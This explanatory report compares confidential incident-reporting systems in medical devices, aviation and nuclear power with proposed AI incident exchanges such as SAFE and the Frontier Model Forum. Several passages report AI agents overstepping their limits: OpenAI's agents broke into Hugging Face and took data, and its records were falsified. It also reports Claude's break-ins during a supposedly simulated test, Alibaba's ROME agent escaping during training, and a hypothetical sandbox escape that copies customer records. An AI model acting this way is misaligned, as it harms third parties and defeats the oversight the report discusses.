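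Breast implants accounted for nearly half a million reports over two decades, including reports of implants that leaked, deflated or moved. The Implant Files, an investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), had already drawn attention to these in late 2018. ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* says the investigation showed how manufacturers had used summary reporting to keep thousands of apparent injuries out of view.

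The FDA responded that it had been winding the program down since mid-2017. It had revoked many exemptions and required the remaining companies to file quarterly reports in MAUDE. RAPS's *FDA to End Alternative Summary Reporting* contrasts this with figures the agency had given the journalists, which show that it accepted more than 190,000 injury reports and 45,000 malfunction reports through the program in the first nine months of 2018. Both accounts could be true if one public summary covered many incidents, but someone searching MAUDE could then easily have mistaken hundreds of injuries for one.

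In June 2019, the FDA formally ended the program and published the files. According to MedTech Dive, the files held more than six million reports, and the agency had granted 108 exemptions over the program's life. Shortly before, an FDA advisory panel had recommended stricter safety requirements for surgical staplers.

Manufacturers had been fairly candid with the FDA, which received millions of reports and had the power to act on them. But secrecy made it hard for anyone else to tell whether it was doing so, and surgeons went on choosing staplers without knowing their failure rates. The program lasted more than 20 years and ended within months of the press exposing its scale. California's SB 53 carries a similar risk because it also keeps individual reports from the public.

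## Confidential incident reports: NASA's aviation system and the proposed AI exchange

American aviation has a safety reporting system that hides only the names of the people who file reports, whereas the FDA's summary program hid whole reports from surgeons. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have been able to report safety problems, including their own mistakes, to NASA, which publishes many of their accounts without names. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can punish them, does not normally learn the names either.

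The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a precedent for a confidential exchange of AI incidents. The Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, published the proposal on behalf of an industry alliance.

### Why pilots distrusted the FAA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

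The FAA started a reporting program in 1975 and promised to waive penalties for most people who used it. Pilots and controllers were wary because the agency that would read their reports also wrote the rules and could suspend their licenses. They had only the FAA's word that it would not use the reports for enforcement. The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect them. NASA had long experience in aviation research, no power over anyone's license and no airline's interests to protect. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it.

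NASA ASRS's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* justifies the design by arguing that the best way to learn why people acted as they did is to ask them. They will generally answer if their names stay secret and their answers cannot get them into disciplinary or legal trouble.

### How NASA handles a report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations development official, describes an incident he reported himself. While flying in California, he clipped a corner of Class B airspace, the zone around a busy airport that pilots need permission to enter. The controller had told him to remain clear, but another radio call drowned out part of the message, and Accascina thought he had been cleared to enter. No harm resulted, but the same kind of interference could mislead another pilot when another aircraft is in the way.

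A report to NASA describes the event and has a detachable strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's analysts, many of them experienced pilots and controllers, first look for hazards that need immediate fixing, such as a misleading chart or a broken runway light. If they find one, they send an alert without the reporter's name to the FAA or whoever else can fix it, though NASA cannot order a repair.

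The analysts may call the reporter to clarify a detail. Then they stamp the strip with the date and mail it back as proof of filing, keeping no copy that could leak. They also remove the names of people and airlines and make the date and time less precise before adding the account to a public database. NASA's monthly bulletin, *Callback*, retells some of the accounts for pilots.

According to *What the evidence list actually defines* (2026), a commentary by the AI company TinyFish, NASA's system has never exposed a reporter's identity. That record would be hard to repeat in AI. A report of a misheard clearance could have come from almost any of the hundreds of thousands of licensed pilots in the United States, but only a few companies could have reported a frontier model's escape.

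### What the immunity covers

A federal regulation bars the FAA from using an ASRS report, or anything it derives from one, in an enforcement action. The FAA can still take action against the pilot using evidence from other sources. If a controller had seen Accascina's plane on radar, for example, the FAA could have built a case from the radar record.

The limited immunity addresses that risk. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule and keep the finding on record, but it waives the fine or license suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

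- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not suggest that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

A pilot can file any number of reports, but someone who breaks rules repeatedly soon loses the benefit of the waiver.

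The system excludes accidents and crimes. NASA sends reports of accidents to accident investigators and reports of crimes to the Justice Department, with the reporter's name attached. It must therefore pass on the most serious findings, but it keeps the rest almost completely secret. This arrangement reduces candor only a little, because investigators will examine an accident whether or not the pilot cooperates. An accident also leaves wreckage and witnesses, while a near miss may leave no evidence except someone's memory.

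ASRS's protection does not cover accidents, and this limit matters to any argument that cites ASRS as a reason to give AI companies immunity. Anthropic's unintended visa applications resemble the events that ASRS protects. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers and took data, which is closer to an accident, so under ASRS's rules OpenAI would have received no protection for reporting it.

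ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early years and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. TinyFish puts the total at over a million. The growth partly reflects easier electronic filing and airlines forwarding reports from their own safety programs, so it is not a pure measure of trust. It also doesn't show that flying became more dangerous, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported, as with drug reactions.

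### Denmark loses confidentiality and restores it

Danish figures are a better test of whether protection makes people more candid, because reports there lost their secrecy and later regained it. In 1997, Denmark's freedom-of-information law forced its aviation regulator to disclose the contents of its incident reports. Operators complained, and accident investigators stopped giving the regulator supplementary information. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half the 1996 level, according to Civil Aviation Administration Denmark (2007).

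The regulator began discussing a new system with the transport ministry that year, and in 2001 Parliament unanimously changed the law. The new system started in August 2001, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper for the United Nations aviation agency. Controllers and pilots now had to report safety incidents, but the law protected them from punishment for what they reported. Under an unusual provision described in SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, revealing a confidential report was an offense, so confidentiality no longer depended on how officials interpreted a public-records law.

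Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, received 15 reports from its controllers in the year before the change and 980 in the first year of the new system.

Parliament made reporting compulsory, confidential and free of punishment at the same time, so the sixtyfold increase cannot show how much each change contributed. Compulsory reporting also probably brought in minor events that nobody would have written up before. The fall in the 1990s was smaller, but it is better evidence of confidentiality's effect because the main change was the loss of confidentiality. People who had been willing to report stopped when they learned that outsiders could read their reports.

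For AI, the Danish case supports GovAI's proposal to pair a reporting duty with safe harbors over the Frontier Model Forum's objection to broad mandates. Denmark's mandate produced far more reports, but it came with strong protection for the people who reported, and California's SB 53 offers AI developers nothing comparable. The Danish law also protected individual employees, not companies. An air traffic controller can admit to a lapse without putting the employer's business at risk, whereas an AI company that reports a failed safeguard is describing a fault in the product it sells.

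Paul Wilson, then head of airport operations at the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, told FlightGlobal he believed that more than ten incidents probably went unreported for each one an air traffic controller reported. If he was right, over 90 percent went unreported, about the same share as in the studies of drug reactions, though his figure was an impression and not a count. Marc Baumgartner, who led the international federation of controllers' associations, blamed the lack of a legal and corporate culture that encouraged confidential reporting. He also pointed out that aviation has too few accidents to learn from them alone.

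### What SAFE would ask of its members

Nvidia and about two dozen other organizations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on July 27, 2026, six days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. On August 4 the alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. By then the alliance had more than 120 members, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting, and the recent breach at Hugging Face was the kind of incident that SAFE is meant to catch.

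According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would have to report when an AI system enters or exploits someone else's computers without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the system has no permission. They would also report certain near misses.

The draft states that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," and a company could not withhold a report on the grounds that it thought the agent was in a simulation. Anthropic's four break-ins would therefore be reportable, even though its staff had told Claude that the test was simulated. SAFE would require a report before anyone had settled the cause, as the FDA's rule on drug reactions does and California's deception category does not.

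After an incident, members would preserve a detailed record. It could include:

- the prompts and the agent's working traces;
- the tools it called and the credentials it used;
- configurations and the versions of the model and its safeguards;
- any approvals that people gave;
- a complete timeline.

The exchange would look for failures that recur across its members and recommend ways to prevent them. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) says the recommendations for preventing agents from straying onto real systems could include blocking internet access by default, listing the targets an agent may touch, and stopping it automatically when its permissions are unclear. Reviewers would also ask whether a cloud or testing partner had undermined a safeguard the developer relied on.

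Jacob Krell, a security executive quoted in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), argues that the proposed exchange would fill a gap left by software vulnerability disclosure. When an agent uses access it should not have had, there may be no software flaw to patch. He expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tests a boundary and fails never makes the news.

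SAFE is about security, however, so the events Axios lists would not include a test showing that a model can explain how to make a pathogen. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threats has the same gap.

No single company or part of the industry would control the exchange. Its members could include developers, businesses that use AI, cloud providers, independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure. Government agencies could take part as "non-controlling observers". Companies might write their confidential reports with a future lawsuit in mind if that status let regulators read them, but without that access regulators would learn little more than the public.

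The Open Secure AI Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation on September 2. Its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments at the time. There has been no public sign since then that the exchange has adopted its rules or begun accepting reports.

### A sandbox escape on SAFE's clock

A hypothetical developer that belongs to SAFE tests a model's hacking skill in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep the model off the internet. On Monday, March 1, 2027, staff discover that the model got out over the weekend and copied customer records from a payroll company. The deadlines below combine the timetable in Axios with the customer deadline reported by Cybersecurity Dive, and assume that both run from the developer's discovery of the escape.

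| Deadline | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Developer tells the payroll company | The victim |
| 72 hours: Thursday, March 4 | Customers receive notice if someone has credibly exposed their data | Affected customers |
| Four business days: Friday, March 5 | Developer sends an initial confidential report | SAFE |
| 30 days: March 31 | Developer publishes a preliminary factual report, if security, the law and the investigation allow | The public, including regulators |
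| 90 days: May 30 | Developer gives an update on its repairs | SAFE, and others if the developer publishes it |

The most useful step for the victim, the payroll company, is to shut the model out, which it can begin doing on the first day without any analysis by SAFE. The customers are harder to reach, because the developer may not know whose records its model copied until the payroll company checks. By Friday, SAFE has enough information to ask other members whether they have seen the same failure. If two of them had left a similar gap in their sandboxes, SAFE could warn the rest before any investigation was complete.

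A US regulator might hear nothing for the first month, since California did not count the similar attack on Hugging Face as reportable. In the EU, a developer that had signed the code of practice would probably have to notify the AI Office within five days. SAFE does not change that duty.

The public deadline would have changed little in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI publicly took responsibility six days before a confidential report to SAFE would have been due, and its full technical report followed 36 days after that announcement. The exchange, had it existed, might have helped more if Hugging Face, the victim, had reported the attack immediately after stopping it on July 13. SAFE could then have asked every developer in the group to check its logs, but this would have worked only if OpenAI had been a member.

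The reporting clock starts only when a developer notices an incident. In this example, staff found the escape after a weekend, but a company with poor monitoring might take months to find one and still meet every deadline.

### Where SAFE departs from its model

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's system, in which investigators can use data from an aircraft's flight recorder. He compared the recorder to an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and can log everything it does. The comparison mixes two parts of aviation safety, since flight recorders mainly serve accident investigations, while ASRS relies on people's written reports of events that usually caused no harm. Under SAFE, companies would report on themselves but would have to provide the kind of evidence that accident investigators want.

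| | ASRS | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individuals in aviation | Organizations that join |
| Obligation to report | None | Members agree to report listed events |
| Who receives reports | NASA, a public body without enforcement power | The exchange, with no public host |
| Identity | NASA returns the name strip and removes identifying details | De-identification is a design principle but no system exists yet |
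| Protection from penalty | FAA waives penalties for qualifying violations | None |
| Use in enforcement | FAA may not use reports, except on accidents and crimes | No bar |
| Regulator's role | Pays for the system and receives de-identified warnings | Non-controlling observer that keeps its legal powers |
| What others can read | Public database and bulletins | Preliminary reports and guidance, subject to exceptions |

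SAFE gives companies no immunity, so the records they preserve could be used against them. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* quotes the draft's statement that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights" and warns that lawyers suing a company could demand its logs. It predicts that companies will respond to this risk, presumably by saying less.

That is a real deterrent, but the same records would make a company easier to hold to account. An investigator with a subpoena would benefit if the company had already promised to keep full records that its agents could not falsify the way OpenAI's agents did. SAFE could therefore help regulators investigate incidents they already know about, while doing little to encourage companies to disclose others.

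While it remains in force, the 2015 law might protect companies from lawsuits over sharing an intrusion's technical details through SAFE, but not from liability for letting an agent attack someone.

Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share, but organizations that had already joined were the least likely to object. The absence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google is better evidence of SAFE's prospects, since their models caused several of the incidents that prompted it. The alliance is also relying on security teams' habit of exchanging warnings about hackers, but a SAFE report may describe a company's own failure.

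### A host, and someone watching

Accascina supports SAFE but thinks it lacks the feature that made him willing to report. He reported to a public body with no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the outcome. The organizations that take part in SAFE would run it, and its draft includes no role for an international public institution. He fears that a few companies close to the leading AI markets will decide what counts as an incident before anyone else has a say.

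Accascina compares this with the internet's system of names and addresses. In 1998, the US government published plans that led to private management of the system, but it did not finish handing over oversight until 2016. Accascina, who contributed to the 1998 plans, thinks private leadership was sensible and that the mistake was to leave international legitimacy for later. He wants bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations to help define incidents and distribute the lessons, but not to have a veto or see confidential reports.

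This might make SAFE's definitions fairer, but it would not create an equivalent of NASA. NASA matters here because it holds the reports, while the public institutions in Accascina's proposal would not see companies' reports. A company worried about who reads its report would still be sending it to an exchange that its competitors help run.

Accascina's proposal on publication is stronger. The draft would let safety concerns limit what SAFE publishes, and he asks whose safety that means, since a company may sincerely confuse danger to the public with damage to its reputation. He wants reports to stay confidential but lessons to be public by default, with exceptions that are narrow, documented, open to review and temporary. The company could correct errors and point out specific dangers, but someone else would decide whether to publish. Under that rule, the FDA's device files would not have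 stayed hidden for two decades.

A reader, Justin Philip Flores, replied that the comparison with aviation overlooks that pilots report because they gain immunity, which he thinks lawmakers would be reluctant to offer AI companies after a summer of escapes. Air traffic controllers and military radar can also see aircraft without a pilot's report, but nobody outside a laboratory can watch its models this way. He cites an agent called ROME that escaped during training at the Chinese company Alibaba. A firewall caught it, and the team at first suspected an ordinary security problem. According to Flores, the company mentioned the episode only as an anecdote in a long technical paper, and the press did not notice it for months.

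Five days before OpenAI took responsibility, Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, so Flores exaggerates when he says the public knew nothing of the recent incidents until the developers spoke. Outsiders have some chance of discovering the events at the center of SAFE's rules, because an escape that reaches another company may leave traces there. But there is almost no chance that they will discover a near miss that stays inside the laboratory, and Krell expects reports of such near misses to be the most useful.

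Radar also helps explain why immunity encourages pilots to report. A pilot who has strayed into controlled airspace may expect the FAA to find out, and filing a report within ten days is an easy way to guard against a penalty. A developer that catches its own agent probing the limits of a sandbox may reasonably expect nobody else to find out. Immunity gives a company little reason to report if it can avoid punishment by saying nothing, so lawmakers who copied the NASA waiver for AI might get fewer reports than they hoped.

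Outside surveillance is not enough either. Danish controllers worked with radar before and after 2001, yet Naviair received only 15 reports in the year before the law changed. When Flores asked what SAFE could offer without comparable leverage, Accascina answered that it would at least provide a common system of record where none exists. A shared record would help companies that already want to learn from one another, but it would not give companies that prefer to keep quiet a new reason to report.

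## Industry consortia: nuclear power's INPO and the Frontier Model Forum

SAFE's members would run their own exchange of incident reports. American nuclear power companies have done something similar since 1979 through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which reviews how its members run their plants and circulates confidential reports on what goes wrong. INPO works alongside a powerful federal regulator, whereas the Frontier Model Forum, which runs an exchange for AI developers, has no such regulator to work with.

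### Reviews, event reports and peer pressure

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators, misreading the situation, cut the flow of cooling water. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake without serious damage, but nobody had warned the operators at Three Mile Island. A presidential commission concluded that it was not enough for plants to obey the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses them and can fine their owners. It wanted the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", and the utilities founded INPO in response.

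INPO's teams visit every plant, about once every 17 months when GAO published *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). They judge each plant against objectives broader and stricter than the legal minimum, and leave the utility to decide how to meet them. INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant.

INPO also looks for lessons in plants' mishaps. US plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year in the early 1980s, according to an NRC document from that period, and screening them all would have been expensive for any one utility. INPO screens them centrally and warns every operator about problems that could recur elsewhere. In February 1990, for example, it sent out a report on a type of relief valve that had caused trouble at several plants. A badly adjusted valve could leak enough to disable the safety system it was attached to.

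INPO has no legal powers, so it relies on peer pressure. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* explains that the industry built INPO on the premise that a single accident could ruin everyone. Well-run utilities therefore have a stake in the worst-run plant. INPO also gives its evaluations to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a utility-sponsored insurer that covers damage to plants and part of the cost of replacement electricity during an outage. Such an insurer has an obvious reason to charge badly run plants more, though GAO did not establish that it did.

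### What the regulator may read

The NRC and INPO have a series of written agreements, which GAO described as not legally binding. The current one dates from December 1, 2022, according to a meeting notice from the NRC (2026). GAO gives the fullest account of how the arrangement worked in practice. Under instructions that the NRC revised in August 1990, its resident inspectors, who are stationed at the plants, had to:

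- read each INPO evaluation of their plant and record that they had done so;
- check whether it broadly agreed with the NRC's own inspections;
- make sure that the utility had told the NRC about any significant safety problem INPO had found;
- leave the report at the plant, without copying it or using it as a basis for regulatory action.

The last instruction is a use limit the regulator imposed on itself. If an evaluation suggested an urgent danger, an inspector could still ask the utility what it was doing about it. NRC staff could not recall this happening. They said inspectors usually knew about serious problems already, because the law requires utilities to report significant events directly to the NRC, which publishes the reports.

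Retire Nine Mile One, a coalition critical of a plant in New York State, complained that INPO did not have to share its findings with the NRC. Under the agreement, significant problems were expected to reach the NRC, but the utilities' own duty to report them was a much firmer guarantee because the NRC could enforce it.

The NRC still gave up some of its own inspections. In 1981 it sent special teams to examine how managers ran ten plants. The next year it cut these inspections to between three and six a year, because INPO was doing similar work that NRC staff considered more thorough. Neither the NRC's reviews nor INPO's could be relied on to find faulty equipment. An NRC team inspected Davis-Besse in the summer of 1984, and the plant later lost the system that supplies water to its steam generators after a series of equipment failures and operator errors. The NRC then replaced the management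 reviews with detailed inspections of particular safety systems.

By 1991, GAO had found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. But it found that the NRC had dropped about 12 public safety notices in two years because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One concerned the relief valves. The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, so it dropped roughly one in 16. Anyone could still read the original reports of what had happened at each plant, but the public did not learn that the NRC thought the problem might affect other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish the notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

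### Critical Mass v. NRC

In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, requested the NRC's copies of INPO's event reports under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused because INPO had supplied the reports on condition that they stay confidential, and the Act's Exemption 4 protects confidential "commercial or financial information." The group then sued the NRC.

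Under a 1974 precedent, information was confidential if releasing it would probably either make it harder for the government to get such information in future or substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. The first judge found for the NRC in 1986. He accepted that the agency could force utilities to hand over the reports, but thought compulsion would be "less conducive to candor, accuracy, and timeliness." Since the NRC could demand the reports, the appeal judges wanted evidence that disclosure would make the reports worse. In 1991 they asked to hear from ordinary plant employees whose testimony could show whether secrecy affected what employees told INPO.

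The lower court never took that testimony, because the full D.C. Circuit set the 1991 decision aside and reheard the case. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), it ruled seven to four for the NRC. The majority kept the old test for information that the law compels people to provide, but held that volunteered information is confidential if the supplier would not customarily make it public. They considered it common sense that people will stop cooperating if the government betrays their confidences.

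Critical Mass warned that agencies and companies could now hide information by arranging for companies to volunteer what the agency could have demanded. It alleged that this had already happened, and that the NRC had shelved a plan for much wider mandatory reporting once INPO offered to run a voluntary system. The majority replied that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public.

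Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, objected in her dissent that courts would no longer check whether a supplier's secrecy was reasonable. A company could make a whole category of information confidential just by withholding it long enough to establish a custom.

A few years later, aviation reports in Denmark halved after they became public, which supports the majority's view of how people behave. But the judges decided the case without the evidence that would have tested that view at INPO, and their rule gave agencies a reason to prefer voluntary reports even where a mandate would have produced more information.

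The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 1993 (Department of Justice, *The Critical Mass Distinction Under Exemption 4*, 1993). It took up the same exemption in 2019, in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*, after a South Dakota newspaper asked how much individual stores earned from food stamps. The justices voted six to three to reject the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. They held that commercial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. They did not decide whether the promise is essential. Ginsburg joined a partial dissent that would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

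The 2019 test does not distinguish between volunteered and compelled information, which weakens one argument for leaving AI reporting voluntary. A federal agency could require developers to report, promise them confidentiality, and probably keep the reports from the public. But neither ruling limits what the agency itself may do with a report. For INPO's members, those limits come from the NRC's own instructions, which the NRC could change.

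### The Frontier Model Forum's exchange

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025, all six signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that undermine a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks (ways of wording a request to get past them) or poisoned training data.
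- **Threats:** attempts to break into or manipulate models, including who is behind them and what methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

The last category goes well beyond the 2015 law on cyber threats and covers the findings developers have most reason to keep quiet. Incidents have no separate category. An agent's escape from a test could reveal a vulnerability or a worrying capability, but the published categories do not clearly require or even invite a report of what the agent did to a victim.

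The Forum is funded by its member companies and registered under 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations. When the companies founded it, they said they would set up its charter, funding and executive board themselves. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and its executive director, Chris Meserole, avoided recommending specific policy measures when he spoke to a House subcommittee on June 4, 2026. But a member that disliked how the Forum handled the findings it supplied could stop supplying them, and no outside authority could make it resume.

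Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers who share safety research directly risk breaking antitrust law, so they need a third party, public or private, to handle the sharing. For instance, an intermediary can pass on a jailbreak but leave out the sender's release date and plans for its next model. The Forum spent a year working with its members' lawyers to determine the scope of its exchange and the legal protections.

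A third party reduces the antitrust risk but doesn't remove it, because competitors can also collude through a shared intermediary. More than a year after the agreement, the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, was still asking for clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allow companies to share (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He also wanted to know when information that companies volunteer to the government might become public. The 2019 ruling already answers much of that question for federal agencies.

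The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, says that members had exchanged information in all three categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum used some of it to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update doesn't give the number of reports, name the companies that sent them, or describe any flaw that a company fixed as a result. Even the much-criticized federal service for sharing cyber threats published yearly totals. Without such totals, outsiders cannot tell whether the six companies share information regularly or only occasionally.

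No public record shows that the exchange has passed a finding to any government. The 2025 agreement restricted sharing to member companies. In February 2026, the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers first, and to set up further channels that could include governments "as needed". In its slides for a federal workshop that May, the Forum said it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting."

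Governments receive the Forum's public reports, and many developers also have their own voluntary channels to US officials, as Meserole mentioned in his testimony. Those channels run through individual companies, not through the Forum, so officials who learn of a finding from one company would not necessarily know whether others had found the same thing.

Meserole told Congress that he had joined the Forum because the public and policymakers would need trusted channels to learn about AI capabilities and risks. He also said that policymakers had paid too little attention to AI's growing hacking ability, and that anyone surprised by Anthropic's Mythos should take it as a wake-up call. By then the exchange had covered offensive hacking ability for over a year. Public benchmarks had shown the trend since 2024, so he could fairly answer that no one needed a secret channel to anticipate Mythos.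 But if officials were caught off guard, the exchange had done little to prevent it.

Meserole advised strengthening existing channels, because building on established relationships would be quicker than creating new institutions. That is sensible where a channel already reaches the government, but as far as outsiders can tell, the Forum's channel would first have to be extended to include it.

### Promises to share with governments

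Developers had promised to share such information before the exchange existed. In 2023, 15 companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included sharing information with governments and other companies about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, four of them about information sharing, and looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept the commitments by the end of 2024. All 16 had joined a forum for sharing information, and seven belonged to one that shared information about risks. Nine had shared information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing nonpublic information with a government.

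Even those two scores are weak evidence of what officials learned. The companies earned them by signing agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, the federal testing body at the time, examine their models. Such an agreement gives officials access but does not show that a developer told them about a problem it had found. Similarly, most of the seven companies credited for a forum on risks got that credit largely because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed their sharing agreement three months after the study's cutoff.

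The scores could also be too low. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published about themselves, and the companies had not promised to publish what they told governments. Some may have briefed officials in secret. The two people scoring each question initially agreed only about three-quarters of the time, partly because the commitments were vague. MIT Technology Review had earlier sent questions to the first seven signatories, and six replied. It likewise found less evidence of progress on information sharing than on testing models or funding safety research.

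Forum members scored 74 percent on average across all the commitments, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. But its members were among the largest developers and the first to sign, and they may have had more staff to document their work. Four of the six members, however, got no credit for sharing information with governments.

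### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an organization, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful models before release. OpenAI said on September 15 that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea was modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

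Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that they had first wanted a body under federal supervision, but a draft executive order to create one did not win enough support within the administration.

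The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as it is provisionally named, would set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also support outside testing of models, accredit auditors and specify how developers should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that draws on The Information's reporting, the planners had not decided whether the Authority would test models itself. Some thought the Commerce Department's testing center lacked the resources to do all the work. The planners also had not decided who could join, but they did not expect to cover Meta or many developers of open models at first.

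None of these accounts specifies who would receive the incident reports. If developers sent them to the Authority, it would become an intermediary, and its charter would have to specify what it passes on. If it only wrote the rules, it could still have great influence, because legislators with too few technical staff might copy its definition of an incident into law. California's definition was too narrow to cover the Hugging Face breach, and the company responsible for that breach would help write the Authority's definition.

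Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts the need for guardrails but disputes who should write them. His company competes with theirs, but the concern is reasonable, since a testing standard that a company with thousands of engineers can easily afford can ruin one with fifty.

The comparison with FINRA also leaves out what makes FINRA effective. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and oversees its work, and the law requires most firms that sell securities to the public to belong, so expulsion can put a broker out of business. The Authority would have neither a supervisor nor compulsory membership, and Stan reports that its enforcement powers remain undefined. Ball's scheme for private governance, by contrast, would have government officials authorize several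 competing private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over misuse by their customers.

There was no public sign by early December 2026 that the Authority had opened.

### What INPO has that AI lacks

| | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every operator of a US nuclear plant | Six large developers |
| How it learns of problems | Plant visits, event reports and comments from employees | Members send what they choose |
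| Regulator's access | NRC inspectors read plant evaluations | No access known |
| Insurer's access | One utility-sponsored insurer | None under the 2025 agreement |
| Published record of its work | Little, though the NRC publishes plants' event reports | General descriptions |

The NRC can read INPO's evaluations without acting on them because it has other ways of getting the facts. Around 1980 it conducted about 6,000 inspections a year. Utilities must report significant events to it, and they cannot run a plant without its license. If INPO stopped cooperating, the NRC could order the utilities to hand over INPO's reports. INPO's secrecy therefore does the regulator very little harm, and mainly keeps INPO's analysis from the public.

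No US agency has comparable powers over AI developers. A developer needs no license to train or release a model, and California's reporting duty is narrow. A federal agency that promised today to read the Forum's reports without acting on them might have no independent way to establish the same facts. The European Commission is better placed because it can fine developers of the most powerful models and demand documents from them.

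Utilities also have a reason to support INPO because they can expect stricter rules from the regulator if the industry polices itself badly. The White House has put less pressure on AI developers. According to 李, it told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. After the companies made new promises in September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Critical Mass accused the NRC of something similar in the 1980s, but the NRC kept its licenses, inspectors and reporting rules.

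INPO also covers its whole industry, whereas the Forum does not include Nvidia or xAI, which both signed the September commitments. A company outside the Forum's exchange neither receives warnings through it nor contributes any, but its accidents can still damage members' reputations.

Shared reputation also gives AI developers less reason to cooperate than it gave nuclear utilities. In 1979, most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories, so a utility in Ohio lost no customers by admitting a mistake to one in Pennsylvania. AI developers sell similar products to the same businesses, so one company can use another's mistakes to win customers. After the summer's incidents, the Federal Trade Commission sent subpoenas to both OpenAI and Anthropic, but California sued only OpenAI.

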